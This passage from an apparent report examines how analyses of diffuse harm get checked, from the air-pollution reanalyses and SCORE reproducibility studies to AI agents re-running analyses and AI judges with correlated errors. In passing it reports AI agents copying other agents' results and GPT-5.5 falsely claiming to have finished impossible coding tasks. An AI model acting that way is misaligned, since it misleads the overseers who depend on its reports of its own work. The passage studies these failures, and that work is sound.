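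A second study, published in 1995, used American Cancer Society records on 552,138 adults. It put the difference between the most and least polluted cities at 17 per cent. In 1997 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) relied partly on these two studies to set its first limits on fine particles. According to the Harvard School of Public Health's *Prevailing winds* (2012), the EPA expected the limits to prevent 15,000 premature deaths a year and to cost $6 to 8 billion. Industry spokesmen put the cost in the hundreds of billions.

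### What critics could do by reading

Critics first worked from the published papers alone, and several of their objections were good. People in polluted cities might have smoked more or exercised less than the statistical adjustments accounted for. The researchers had also measured pollution over only a few years, although it changed during the study. Answering these objections required the individual records.

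Harvard refused to release the records because the researchers had promised participants confidentiality. In Washington, protesters from an industry-backed group wore white lab coats and accused the university of hiding data. James Ware, then acting dean, later said the team had also refused because it did not want a hostile group combing through the data for anything to attack. That worry is understandable, but the refusal meant that only the people who had done the study could check it.

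The compromise was to hand the records to the Health Effects Institute, a research body that typically gets half its money from the EPA and half from makers of vehicles and engines.

### Thirty-one people and three years

Harvard asked the Health Effects Institute to reanalyze its Six Cities Study in April 1997, according to the institute's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study and the American Cancer Society* (2000). The American Cancer Society later asked the institute to include its study too. The institute appointed a panel of nine experts, held a workshop for 75 people and invited research teams to apply, and thirteen did. In November 1997, after ruling on conflicts of interest, it chose a Canadian group led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa. The parties signed a data access agreement in March 1998, eleven months after Harvard's request, and the report came out in July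 2000.

Krewski's team had 31 members. The expert panel that oversaw them included Suresh Moolgavkar and Sverre Vedal, both of whom had published criticisms of this kind of research. A separate advisory board had members from Mobil, General Motors, the United Auto Workers and the American Lung Association. These arrangements took time, but they made it hard for either side to dismiss the result as the other side's work.

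The agreement required the team to set up a secure computing facility and to return or dispose of its copies of the original data when the project ended. Nobody could pass the data on without the original researchers' consent. The reanalysis therefore let one group of outsiders check the studies, and everyone else had to trust that group. John Graham, who had been a risk analyst at Harvard and then overseen regulation at the White House, was still asking in 2012 for the data to be made public.

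Checking was quicker than producing. The project took a little over three years and covered two studies, while the Six Cities study alone took nearly two decades from its first interviews to the 1993 paper. Most of the time was saved because Krewski's team used existing data and did not have to wait for deaths among the participants. But President Clinton approved the new limits in 1997, three years before the results came out, so the check could only inform the next review of the limits.

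### What the audit and the re-run found

Krewski, Burnett and colleagues first audited the data and reproduced the published numbers, then tried other methods. For the Six Cities study, auditors spent two weeks with the original records and drew random samples of 250 questionnaires and 250 death certificates. One questionnaire and two certificates were missing. The auditors disagreed with the original classification of the cause of death in two cases, and found error rates of 5 to 6 per cent in the answers about exposure to dust and fumes at work.

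The most important error was in a computer program that stopped counting some participants too early, which lost about 1 per cent of the total time that people had spent in the study. The loss was greatest in two of the cleaner cities, so it could have distorted the comparison between cities, but correcting it made no material difference.

The American Cancer Society study had larger errors. Programming mistakes had left out 7,706 women who used to smoke and 5,421 deaths among women, nearly a tenth of all the deaths. Putting them back slightly strengthened the results. The association between sulfate (a component of fine particles) and death became statistically significant among women who had ever smoked.

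The auditors could not check everything. The Six Cities team's original database of air measurements no longer existed, so the auditors had to infer from later files which readings the researchers had thrown out. They found that the rules for excluding readings had differed from year to year. The cancer society had destroyed its paper questionnaires after microfilming them and lost other records when it moved from New York to Atlanta. Nobody had the raw pollution data for the society's study, so the auditors assembled a new set from government archives.

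Using the original data and methods, the team closely reproduced both studies' results. It got a risk ratio of 1.28 for the Six Cities study, compared with the published 1.26, and 1.18 for the cancer society study, compared with 1.17.

### What the re-analysis changed

Krewski's team then varied the analysis. The Health Effects Institute gives dozens of estimates, of which these are among the most informative:

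| Change | Study | Pollutant | Risk ratio before | Risk ratio after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many more personal traits held constant | Six Cities | Fine particles | 1.29 | 1.27 |
| Yearly pollution levels instead of one average | Six Cities | Fine particles | 1.32 | 1.16 |
| New pollution data for the same 50 cities | Cancer society | Fine particles | 1.18 | 1.14 |
| Region of the country held constant | Cancer society | Fine particles | 1.29 | 1.16 |
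| Population growth held constant | Cancer society | Sulfate | 1.15 | 1.06 |
| Sulfur dioxide held constant | Cancer society | Sulfate | 1.16 | 1.04 |

The starting figures differ because the team used several statistical models and sets of cities.

The critics' most obvious objections failed. Controlling for smoking and other personal traits in more detail hardly changed the estimates. Neither did adding two new measures of how dirty or dangerous people's jobs were, at least for deaths from all causes. The objection that pollution had changed over time had more support. When the team used each year's pollution level, the excess risk in the Six Cities study fell by half, though it remained statistically significant.

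The largest reductions came from adjusting for other differences between cities. The Six Cities study could do very little of this because everyone in a city had the same recorded pollution level, which gave it only six levels to compare despite its thousands of participants. The team therefore ran most of these tests on the cancer society data, which covered 154 cities, and tried 20 city-level traits, including income, temperature and hospital beds. Only population growth and sulfur dioxide, a gas that also comes from burning coal, made much difference.

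These results have several possible explanations. Healthier people may have left declining, polluted cities, which would make the original estimates too high. Sulfur dioxide may itself be harmful, or it may be more common in places with some other danger. But it also turns into sulfate in the air, so holding it constant may remove part of the effect the researchers wanted to measure, much as controlling for education may do in the payroll data on young workers. The panel that reviewed the reanalysis warned that the geographical adjustments may also have removed too much of the effect of pollutants that spread over whole regions.

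The team also found a difference by education that nobody had reported. In the cancer society study, the risk ratio for fine particles was 1.35 among people who had not finished high school and 1.06 among those with more than a high-school education. This difference may matter more than the average to a regulator who gives extra weight to the worse-off.

Harvard described the outcome as a confirmation, and the reanalysis did confirm the basic association between dirty air and death. The reanalysis team concluded more cautiously that more than one component of the pollution mixture might account for the extra deaths. The review panel agreed and added that no single study of this kind can establish a cause. The reanalysis therefore gave regulators more confidence that city air was killing people, but also more reason to doubt which pollutant to cut.

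### An error that outside review missed

Another study overseen by the same institute shows what careful review can overlook. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University compared daily deaths with daily pollution in the 90 largest American cities, under the institute's quality controls and review. They estimated that deaths rose by 0.41 per cent for every extra 10 micrograms of particles per cubic metre of air.

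In 2002, while testing the analysis against other assumptions, members of the original team found that a little-known feature of their statistical software had inflated the estimate to 0.41 per cent. O'Keefe (2002), in *Health Effects of Particulate Matter*, told the US Senate that the corrected figure was 0.21 per cent. Re-running the code in the same software would have produced 0.41 per cent again.

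Other air pollution researchers had used the same software, so the EPA and its scientific advisers had to work out which other important studies needed recalculating. Before the discovery, a reader might reasonably have taken agreement among those studies as independent support for their findings.

### Re-running 143 papers

The SCORE programme (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence) gives a broader picture of how often checks find problems than one famous case can. The US military's research agency, DARPA, funded it from 2019, and its main results appeared in April 2026. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), 865 researchers took part. They drew claims from 3,900 papers published between 2009 and 2018 in 62 journals, in fields from economics to criminology, so all the papers had already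 passed the journals' own review, which mostly involves reading the paper.

In *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) tried to repeat the original analyses on the original data. Data were available for only 144 of the 600 papers they started with (24 per cent). For another 38, they found the underlying sources and could try to reconstruct the dataset. They completed assessments of 143 papers. About 54 per cent reproduced precisely and 74 per cent reproduced at least approximately, with effects within 15 per cent and p-values within 0.05 of the published ones.

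Success depended heavily on what the authors had shared:

| What the checkers had | At least approximately reproduced | Precisely reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Data and code | 91% | 77% |
| Data only | 73% | 43% |
| Only the underlying sources | 38% | 11% |

The middle row comes from a slightly earlier version of the paper. In that version, the checkers reproduced the findings of about 63 per cent of the papers with both data and code by doing little more than running the code. Re-running can therefore take very little effort, but only if the authors have provided their data and code. Without these, the checker has to retrace much of the original work from a written description, which is not much easier than producing the analysis.

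A failed re-run is also hard to interpret. WesternU's *Can Published Findings Be Reproduced?* points out that the checker may have made a mistake, or the description of the method may have been incomplete. Seven papers counted as failures because the checkers started work but found the materials inadequate to finish it. The low rate for reconstructed datasets probably reflects missing instructions as much as wrong results.

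Data sharing varied widely by field. In the earlier version, data were available for 54 per cent of papers in political science and 39 per cent in economics, but only 3 per cent in education. Eleven of the economics papers used data that the authors could not share for legal or ethical reasons, the same obstacle that keeps outsiders from re-running the payroll study of young workers. Sharing has probably become more common since 2018, when 27 per cent of the 62 journals required authors to share data, compared with 52 per cent in 2025.

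### Five analysts for each claim

In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, Aczel, Szaszi and colleagues (2026) picked 100 studies and gave one claim from each, along with the paper and its data, to at least five analysts. Each analyst re-analysed the data with the method they thought best and reported a single result. 457 analysts produced 504 re-analyses.

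About 74 per cent of the re-analyses reached the original conclusion, 24 per cent found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2 per cent found the opposite effect. All the analysts agreed with the original conclusion on 34 of the 100 claims, and more than half agreed with it on 80.

If every re-analysis had the same 74 per cent chance of agreeing, five would all agree only about 22 per cent of the time. The actual figure was 34 per cent, which suggests that disagreement was concentrated in certain studies. It also means that one re-analysis that agrees is weak evidence that a claim is robust, since the next analyst might well disagree.

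Analysts who rated themselves as more expert did not agree with the original more often, and studies with larger samples were not more robust. The type of study mattered more. Every re-analysis supported the original claim for nearly half of the experiments, but for less than a third of the observational studies, in which researchers analyse what people did without assigning them to groups. Most evidence on diffuse harm comes from observational studies, which Aczel and colleagues suggest leave analysts more choices than experiments do.

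Analysts in this project disagreed less than the 73 teams that studied immigration. Aczel and colleagues note that earlier projects of this kind may have picked questions on which analysts were especially likely to disagree, while theirs began with a random sample. But their sample was still favourable, because they left out papers whose data they could not obtain and papers that had failed a re-run. The analysts could also see the original method, which may have influenced their own.

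The effect sizes agreed less well than the conclusions. Aczel and colleagues converted the results to Cohen's *d*, which expresses a difference between groups in standard deviations. Only 34 per cent of the re-analyses came within 0.05 of the original value, and 57 per cent within 0.20. The new estimates also tended to be smaller, averaging 0.49, against 0.73 for the originals.

Even the stricter of these tests would be far too loose for an effect as small as the companion app's. If well-being scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, the app's loss of 0.004 points is a Cohen's *d* of 0.002. Two analyses could differ by 25 times that amount, and disagree about whether the app helped or hurt, but still count as having found the same result.

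### Collecting new evidence

Re-analysing the same data cannot reveal that the original sample was a fluke. To check for that, Tyner and colleagues tested 274 claims from 164 papers on data the original researchers had not used (*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, 2026). Some teams ran new experiments or surveys, while others found existing datasets.

The replications produced a statistically significant effect in the original direction for 151 claims, or 55 per cent. The rate was 49 per cent when each paper was counted once. The typical replication had a better than 99 per cent chance of detecting an effect as large as the original one, so small samples do not explain most of the failures. Across 13 definitions of success, the rate ranged from 29 to 75 per cent.

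The median effect was also smaller the second time, with a correlation of 0.10 instead of 0.25. Some shrinkage was inevitable because the project tested only positive findings, and a result is more likely to be positive if chance has exaggerated it. The same selection could affect a report on social harm that attracted attention because its result was alarming. In the app example, overstating the losses alone by a fifth changes the verdict, and the typical exaggeration here was far larger than that.

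The replications took a lot of work. Teams completed one for 164 of the 198 papers they started on. They also had to decide what would count as testing the same claim. Tyner and colleagues give the example of a 2009 study that used President Obama to prompt political reactions. A later team could use Obama again, the current president, or the leader of the participants' own country, and the right choice depends on what the original claim was about.

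A successful replication can leave a causal claim untested, because replicators deliberately stay close to the original method. A team that repeated the flu vaccine comparison the next winter would probably have found the same misleading difference. Starting again from the research question goes further, because the team is free to choose a better comparison. The SCORE figures therefore measure how often a pattern turns up again, but not how often the original explanation was right.

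### Predicting which claims will hold up

If experts could tell in advance which findings would replicate, regulators could save most of this expense. SCORE tested such predictions in two projects. In repliCATS, small groups assessed claims through structured discussion, and in Replication Markets, people traded on whether claims would replicate. The Center for Open Science reports that, by the best-performing measure for each method, the predictions were right 76 and 78 per cent of the time. Since about half the papers replicated, guessing would have been right about half the time.

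This is good evidence that reading a study helps people predict whether it will replicate. Such predictions would be useful for deciding which of a hundred reports deserve a closer look, but a regulator with a single report would still face nearly a one-in-four chance of a wrong prediction. And because the forecasters were predicting only replication, they could correctly predict that a study would replicate even if it had a bad comparison group that every replication would share.

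A market of trading bots and two other automated methods, MACROSCORE and A+, did worse. None was consistently effective, although earlier research had reported success with machine predictions. The work began in 2019, so these results are not a test of current language models.

SCORE also compared the checks with one another and found that their results were only weakly related. A paper whose numbers reproduced perfectly was not much more likely than others to survive re-analysis or replication, so successfully re-running a paper's code is little evidence that it would pass those more laborious checks.

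### Audits required by law

The reanalysis of the air pollution studies happened because of a political fight, and SCORE because a research agency paid for it. The European Union, by contrast, has made a form of checking routine. Under Article 34 of its Digital Services Act, online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess their systemic risks every year. These risks include effects on elections, public debate, children, public health, and physical and mental well-being. Most of these are diffuse harms, and the company that may be causing them does the first analysis.

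Article 37 requires each company to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditors can demand data, visit premises and question staff. They give an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative, and the company has to respond to any recommendations. To protect the auditors' independence, the law forbids fees that depend on the result and limits how long a company can keep the same auditor.

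The auditors have to judge compliance. Article 34 requires a platform to identify, analyse and assess its risks "diligently", and the European Commission's audit rules focus on how the company did this, such as what information it used and how it weighed the probability and severity of each risk. An auditor may well notice that a company ignored an obvious risk or never tested an important assumption, but is not legally required to produce a second estimate of the harm. A company could choose a reasonable comparison group, document the choice thoroughly and get a positive opinion, even if another reasonable group would have shown much more harm.

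The audit gives outsiders the kind of access that Krewski's team had, but a narrower task. The Health Effects Institute chose that team competitively, with money from both the regulator and the industry, whereas a platform picks and pays its own auditor. Article 40 of the same law comes closer to re-analysis because it lets approved researchers apply for access to platforms' internal data to study systemic risks. They can examine how large a harm is as well as whether the company followed a sound procedure.

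### Costs and catches by level

| Level of check | What it cost | What it caught | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, including prediction | No new data or access | Plausible objections to the air pollution studies; about three-quarters of replication outcomes | Coding errors, the software fault, and whether an objection was correct |
| Legal audit under Article 37 | A yearly audit at the platform's expense, with access to internal data | By design, ignored risks and poor procedure | A wrong estimate from a diligent process |
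| Re-running | Often little work with data and code; two weeks with the records for the Six Cities audit | Thousands of missing deaths; published numbers that did not reproduce in about a quarter of the papers tested | Bad comparison groups and faults in shared software |
| Re-analysing | At least five analysts a claim in SCORE; 31 people for more than two years on the air pollution studies, including the audit | Dependence on sulfur dioxide, region and population growth; different conclusions in about a quarter of SCORE re-analyses | Flukes in the sample and anything nobody measured |
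| Replicating with new data | A new study or a second dataset; 34 of 198 attempts unfinished | Failure of about half the papers; effects less than half as large | A flaw in the method that the new study repeats |

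## Can AI systems redo the analysis cheaply enough, and can the result be trusted?

Re-analysing the two air pollution studies took 31 people more than two years, and much of the cost of such checks is skilled people's time. If AI systems can do that work for a few dollars, the sceptic's case matters much less in practice. Checking an analysis of social harm might still mean redoing it, and so be no easier than producing it, but a regulator only needs the second analysis to be cheap and reliable. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) provides detailed evidence on both cost and reliability.

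### One hundred and fifty agents, six questions

Gao and Xiao modelled their pilot on a study of human analysts in finance, in which 164 teams did the equivalent of about 27 years of work. The pilot gave 150 AI agents, running on Anthropic's Claude models, ten years of trading records for one American stock-market fund. Each agent tested six hypotheses, for example about whether trading volume had changed. The agents worked in isolation because some had found and copied other agents' results in trial runs without it. The pilot cost $1,558 and took about 25 hours.

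The agents disagreed much as people do. Those that measured trading volume in dollars found that it rose by about 6.1 per cent a year, while those that measured it in shares found that it fell by about 4.6 per cent. Both measures are legitimate, and all 150 estimates were statistically significant. The choice between the two measures explained 95 per cent of the variation.

Gao and Xiao then tried to reduce the disagreement through peer review. Two AI reviewers criticised each report, and the agents revised their work. Many agents changed their measures, but the spread of results stayed almost the same. Across the six hypotheses, 28 per cent of the estimates moved towards the middle of the group and 36 per cent moved away from it.

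Next, every agent read the five reports the reviewers had rated highest. Among agents that settled on the same type of measure, the spread shrank by 80 to 99 per cent, but mainly because they imitated the top reports. On trading volume, 87 per cent of the agents that had counted dollars switched to shares, while 68 per cent of those that had counted shares switched to dollars. If the top reports had contained a convincing argument for one measure, the agents should have moved in one direction.

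The agents also considered fewer options than people had. In the human study, 58 per cent of teams used a method based on relative changes. All 150 agents fitted a trend line instead, though the wording of their instructions may have encouraged this. When every agent makes the same choice, comparing their results cannot show whether the result depends on that choice.

### One list of choices instead of a crowd

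Most of the 150 agents had rediscovered the same few choices, so Gao and Xiao replaced the crowd with eight specialised agents. Their method, agentic multiverse analysis, starts from a published paper with its data and code. No agent checks its own work:

1. One agent records the paper's main claim and the figures to reproduce. A person reviews this record.
2. Another agent reproduces the published figures. If it fails, the process stops.
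3. A third lists the options that a researcher might plausibly choose at each step, without judging them. It found between 138 and 266 options per paper.
4. A fourth rates each option valid, questionable or invalid. It also chooses the test of statistical significance before any estimates exist.
5. A fifth writes and runs code for combinations of the most important valid options, usually 100 to 250 specifications.
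6. A sixth reviews the code and sends it back if it finds an error that makes the results untrustworthy.
7. The last two compare the results with what the paper's authors wrote, and produce a report whose figures must all come directly from the code.

Gao and Xiao applied this method to ten studies from a leading management journal. The agents produced 1,755 estimates for $553, or about 32 cents each. The cost per paper ranged from $28 to $96, and the median paper took 3.2 hours of agent time.

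The code reviews found five errors serious enough to invalidate results and 41 other major ones. One agent had presented an invalid procedure as a randomisation test, and another had built a placebo test that the real effect contaminated. Both mistakes would have produced plausible figures, but the AI reviewer caught them before any person looked at the work.

### What the agents found

The agents reproduced the published figures for all ten papers, so re-running alone would have raised no concerns. They then calculated how many of the valid specifications gave an effect in the published direction, and how many gave one that was also statistically significant. Six of the papers show how much the results varied:

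| Paper | Published direction | Also significant | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 30% | Direction holds, but the effect is about half as large |
| C | 95% | 3% | Significance disappears under a stricter test |
| E | 22% | 0% | The published effect comes from a bad comparison |
| F (main analysis) | 100% | 67% | Result holds up well |
| H | 77% | 0% | Verdict depends on the significance test |
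| J | 93% | 47% | Nearly all the supporting estimates fail a placebo test |

Paper E is the most relevant to diffuse harm. In that study, different groups received a treatment at different times. For less than $100, the agents found a flaw in the analysis, which was that the published effect came entirely from comparisons with groups that had already been treated. When the agents removed those comparisons, 78 per cent of the estimates had the opposite sign, though only one of these was statistically significant.

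The agents also tested what the papers said about their own choices. In five papers, an explicit reassurance about a choice did not hold up in the paper's own data. Paper E, for example, reported that its results were similar without certain groups, but leaving those groups out reduced the estimate to almost zero. The papers said little or nothing about many of the choices that mattered most.

These percentages do not show how many of the papers are wrong. A specification can fail because it has too little data to detect a real effect. The ten papers were not a random sample, and Gao and Xiao do not know how often their method raises false alarms. They also keep the papers' identities and detailed results confidential to protect the original authors, so outsiders cannot check the verdicts.

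### A second opinion from another company's model

Gao and Xiao repeated the whole process with an OpenAI model, which reached the same overall verdict as the first model on six of the ten papers. When both models considered the same option, their ratings agreed 66 per cent of the time. They agreed on 74 per cent of the options about statistical methods, but on only 60 per cent of those about what to measure and whom to include, which are largely questions of framing.

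In three of the four cases where the models disagreed about the verdict, they had chosen different significance tests. On Paper H, none of the first model's specifications supported the published claim, compared with 38 per cent of the second model's. When Gao and Xiao asked a third, newer model to choose a test for Papers A and D, it endorsed none of the available tests. Re-analysis by the models did not settle these disputes, but it showed which choice a specialist should examine.

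The fourth disagreement, over Paper I, arose because the second model did not list a control for a difference in trends that existed before the treatment. The first model used that control, and 10 per cent of its specifications supported the published claim, compared with 46 per cent of the second model's. In the cases that Gao and Xiao observed, leaving out an important option made a paper look more robust.

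AI has made re-analysing existing data cheap, but rebuilding still requires new data. Even a perfect version of the method would need data that somebody had already collected, so it could not make up for the companion app survey's omission of users' friends. Cheaper analysts would not have helped the SCORE teams with the many papers whose data they could not obtain.

### Other tests of automated reproduction

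AI agents can often reproduce published results without the original code. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues, 2026) gave agents only the data and a description of the methods from each of 48 social-science papers. The agents largely recovered the published results, though success varied between models and between papers. Some failures were due to the agents' mistakes, and others to incomplete descriptions of the methods in the papers.

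People had already confirmed that all 48 papers were reproducible, so this was a favourable sample. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) similarly includes only tasks that gave identical results in three manual runs. This selection is sensible for measuring the agents' ability because it rules out faults in the original code. But a regulator has to use whichever study bears on the decision, even if it has faults.

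Matching the published figure is also not always the right goal. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes reproducing a result from testing how robust it is. The benchmark for reproduction is the original result, while the benchmark for robustness is the range of results that defensible re-analyses give. An agent that always recovered the published number would do very well at reproduction but could be useless for testing robustness.

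### Do models check better than they produce?

A regulator could also ask an AI system to judge an existing analysis without redoing it. That would be most useful if models were better at checking than at producing. Researchers have compared the two abilities for mathematics, facts and fiction.

For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had three then-leading models write 200 solutions to recent competition problems. Human experts graded all 1,860 steps, and each model then graded its own steps. On most problems, the share of steps a model graded correctly was higher than the share it had written correctly.

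The gap between the checker's accuracy and the solver's is easier to achieve than it sounds, because a checker that approved every step would be right exactly as often as the solver. The gap is therefore the number of errors caught minus the number of correct steps wrongly rejected, divided by the total number of steps. Weaker models approved almost everything. On a scale where guessing scores 50, GPT-5 scored 86.5 and GPT-4.1 scored 56.2. Pandit and colleagues suggest that a model may need some ability to solve such problems before it can check them. Letting models reason for longer improved their checking, but a majority vote among up to 16 quick judgements from one model was hardly better than a single judgement.

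Current models are much stronger at mathematics than the ones tested, but the time the experts spent checking is still informative. They spent more than 500 hours on the 200 solutions, including several rounds of review, or about two and a half hours on each. Gemini 2.5 Pro took up to 15 minutes to write one. People can easily spend longer checking an AI system's work than the system spent producing it.

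How much easier it is for a model to check a fact than to state it depends on how much text about the subject the model was trained on. Davidson and colleagues tested leading models on past share prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers. When the training text covered a subject very little, the models could neither state an answer nor confirm it. With more coverage, they could confirm answers they could not state, and with plenty they could do both. A new companion app would probably have very little coverage, so a model could not check a claim about it from memory.

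*Rubric Curriculum RL* studied fiction, which has no answer key. Small models wrote several stories and chose the best by comparing them in pairs. The chosen stories beat single attempts, and the advantage grew with the number of stories. But this result compares one attempt with the best of many, and a larger AI model decided which stories were better. When the researchers trained a model against a judge that used a fixed list of criteria, the model's scores from that judge rose steadily, but independent comparisons showed no consistent improvement.

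An analysis of social harm includes calculation, facts and judgement. The results on mathematics support using strong models to check code and derivations, as Gao and Xiao did. The results on fiction suggest that comparing two reports may be easier than grading one, though the better report can still be wrong about whether the app did harm. Paper E shows that models sometimes recognise a bad comparison group, but none of these experiments measured whether they can do so more reliably than they can avoid choosing one.

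### Reconstructing the agent's reasoning

A person who has to answer for an AI system's analysis still needs to understand it. In *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching*, Feng and Liu (2026) discuss research that people direct in plain language and AI agents mostly carry out. They argue that reviewing such research takes nearly as much thought as doing it.

Feng and Liu give the example of a 200-line script. Whoever writes it understands it by the time it is finished, but a reviewer has to work out what the script is supposed to do, check each step against that, and decide whether any departure is an error or a harmless variation. The reviewer's effort grows with the script's length and with the number of inferences that build on one another. Judging whether a statistical method suits the data takes the same knowledge as choosing the method. Feng and Liu expect most errors to get through when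 tired reviewers skim plausible work.

This is an argument, not a measurement, and Feng and Liu accept that writing the script oneself is slower. Reviewers also don't need to reconstruct anything when an answer comes with a certificate. For an ordinary estimate, a reviewer can run a separate analysis and compare the results, as the code reviewer in Gao and Xiao's method does for three randomly chosen estimates. If the figures match, the code probably does what its description says. Somebody still has to follow the reasoning to decide whether the code calculates the right thing.

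### Twenty checkers, two opinions

If one AI checker is unreliable, a regulator could pay for twenty. How much this helps depends on whether the checkers make the same mistakes. Let *r* be the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. If *v* is the variance of one checker's error, the average of *n* independent checkers has a variance of *v*/*n*. Correlation multiplies that by 1 + (*n* − 1)*r*, because each checker shares part of its error with the other *n* − 1. The group is therefore worth this many independent checkers:

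*effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)*

With a correlation of 0.5, twenty checkers are equivalent to 20/10.5, or about 1.9, independent checkers. Adding more barely helps, because the effective number can't exceed 1/*r*, which is 2 here.

Three studies of AI judges measured average correlations between 0.36 and 0.56. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested AI judges on whether one sentence follows from another. *SynthAVE* (2026) used a panel to check product descriptions for online shops. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) asked judges which of two answers was better.

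| Study | Judges | Average correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9, from seven model families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21, some sharing a model family | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 3, from three companies | 0.56 | 1.4 |

In Kohli's main test of 1,000 items, all nine judges were wrong on 51. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time, whereas independent judges of the same ability would have been right 99.99 per cent of the time. The full panel was no better than its best member. But the panel in *SynthAVE* did beat each of its members.

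The three judges in the last row were models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and each was right more than 90 per cent of the time. Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from different companies shared about as many errors as Google's models shared with one another, but shared far fewer with weaker open models. Adding five weaker judges to six leading ones raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. Yet majority votes by the three leading judges were slightly more accurate than those by the mixed panel, so greater independence does not guarantee better answers.

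Hossain and colleagues recommend measuring shared mistakes on a small set of examples with trusted answers, but few questions about diffuse harm have such answers. A regulator could use cases like the job programme LaLonde studied, where an experiment provides the answer, or plant known errors in reports and count how many checkers miss the same ones. The results of either test might not carry over to a new question.

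All three panels judged short items with known answers, so the correlation for social analysis could be higher or lower. It may be close to 1 for some choices. For example, all 150 agents in the pilot fitted a trend line.

### Evidence that fails together

Bowkis and colleagues warn that the same problem affects evidence. Ten papers by AI agents may each suggest that the next AI system is safe but all rely on one theory of how AI systems behave. They may also share methods, reviewers' biases, or the model that wrote them.

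Bowkis and colleagues argue that errors in AI research will be harder to find than errors in human research, even if no AI system is trying to deceive anyone. Training rewards work that people approve of, so the remaining mistakes tend to be the ones that people miss. Agents may also make mistakes that no human would, and reviewers do not think to look for these. Agents can produce more research than anyone can check for hidden connections. If reviewers ask an agent to pick out the key papers, they have less to read but must trust its choice. Later systems may rely on arguments that people cannot follow.

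Much of this also applies to diffuse harm. Social scientists infer well-being from survey scores, much as safety researchers have to infer how a system will behave from tests that only approximate real use. Hundreds of specifications run on one survey can all share its flaws. Training AI systems for reviewers' approval is also a concern, because a comparison group can look reasonable to reviewers and still be wrong.

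Other parts apply less well. Analyses of social harm mostly use standard statistical methods, so arguments that humans can't understand are a smaller worry for now. Most of the errors that Gao and Xiao's reviewers caught were ordinary programming mistakes, although we can't infer much from that about the errors they missed. Bowkis and colleagues also accept that later work corrects earlier mistakes in most fields, but they worry that a single wrong verdict on a very capable AI system could be catastrophic. A wrong verdict on a companion app is easier to reverse, though the harm is so diffuse that new data may take years to reveal the mistake.

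### Using AI to assess harm from AI

Bowkis and colleagues describe a plan in which each generation of AI helps to show that the next one is safe. If each assessment independently had a 5 per cent chance of missing a serious flaw, the chance that none of ten assessments missed one would be about 60 per cent. The true risk could be higher, because a flawed system that passes one assessment helps to carry out the next.

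A similar circularity arises when a regulator asks an AI system whether AI companions harm people, or whether people are losing influence to AI. The answer could be wrong even if the system does not favour other AI systems. In Anthropic's study of Claude conversations, users gave above-average ratings to exchanges that could distort their beliefs or choices. A model trained on such ratings might treat users' approval as a sign of benefit, and so miss the harm the regulator asked about. This is not a problem when people can check the answer without trusting the AI system, as they can with a sum of losses.

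One response is to use models from different companies, but this helps voting only modestly, since Hossain and colleagues found similar correlations within and between companies. In *SynthAVE* the correlation was 0.53 within model families and 0.34 between them, so models from different families were still far from independent. Using different models helps more in a search for omissions, because the other models can test an important option that only one of them lists, whereas a vote would discard it. Gao and Xiao therefore recommend combining the options that several models propose, which would have added the missing trend control to the second analysis of Paper I.

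People can also check a random sample of the work, which is a good way to find common errors. If 3 per cent of 1,755 estimates contained a coding mistake, a random sample of 100 would include at least one of the faulty estimates about 95 per cent of the time. Sampling is much worse at exposing an assumption that all the estimates share, because no estimate in the sample will look out of place.

People's time may be better spent on the few choices that the agents have shown to decide the result. In Paper A, the published claim held in 58 per cent of the specifications that used the paper's definition of the outcome, and in 2 per cent of those that used an alternative definition. A specialist could concentrate on which definition is better. Specialists could also list their own options before they see the agents' list. Doing so might have added the relative-change method, which all 150 agents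 left out.

The third reply is to share complete logs. Feng and Liu propose a standard record of the model version, instructions, actions and outputs at every step. They note that current tools usually record only part of this. Such a record is better evidence than an agent's own account of its work, because that account can be false. For example, Bowkis and colleagues cite tests in which GPT-5.5 was given impossible coding tasks and, 29 per cent of the time, falsely claimed to have finished them. Logs would also show whether supposedly independent checkers had copied from one another.

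The logs of 150 agents would be far too long for most people to read, so people would probably ask another AI system to search them. If the system points to a suspicious step, a person can examine it. If the system reports that nothing is wrong, the person has to decide how far to trust that report.
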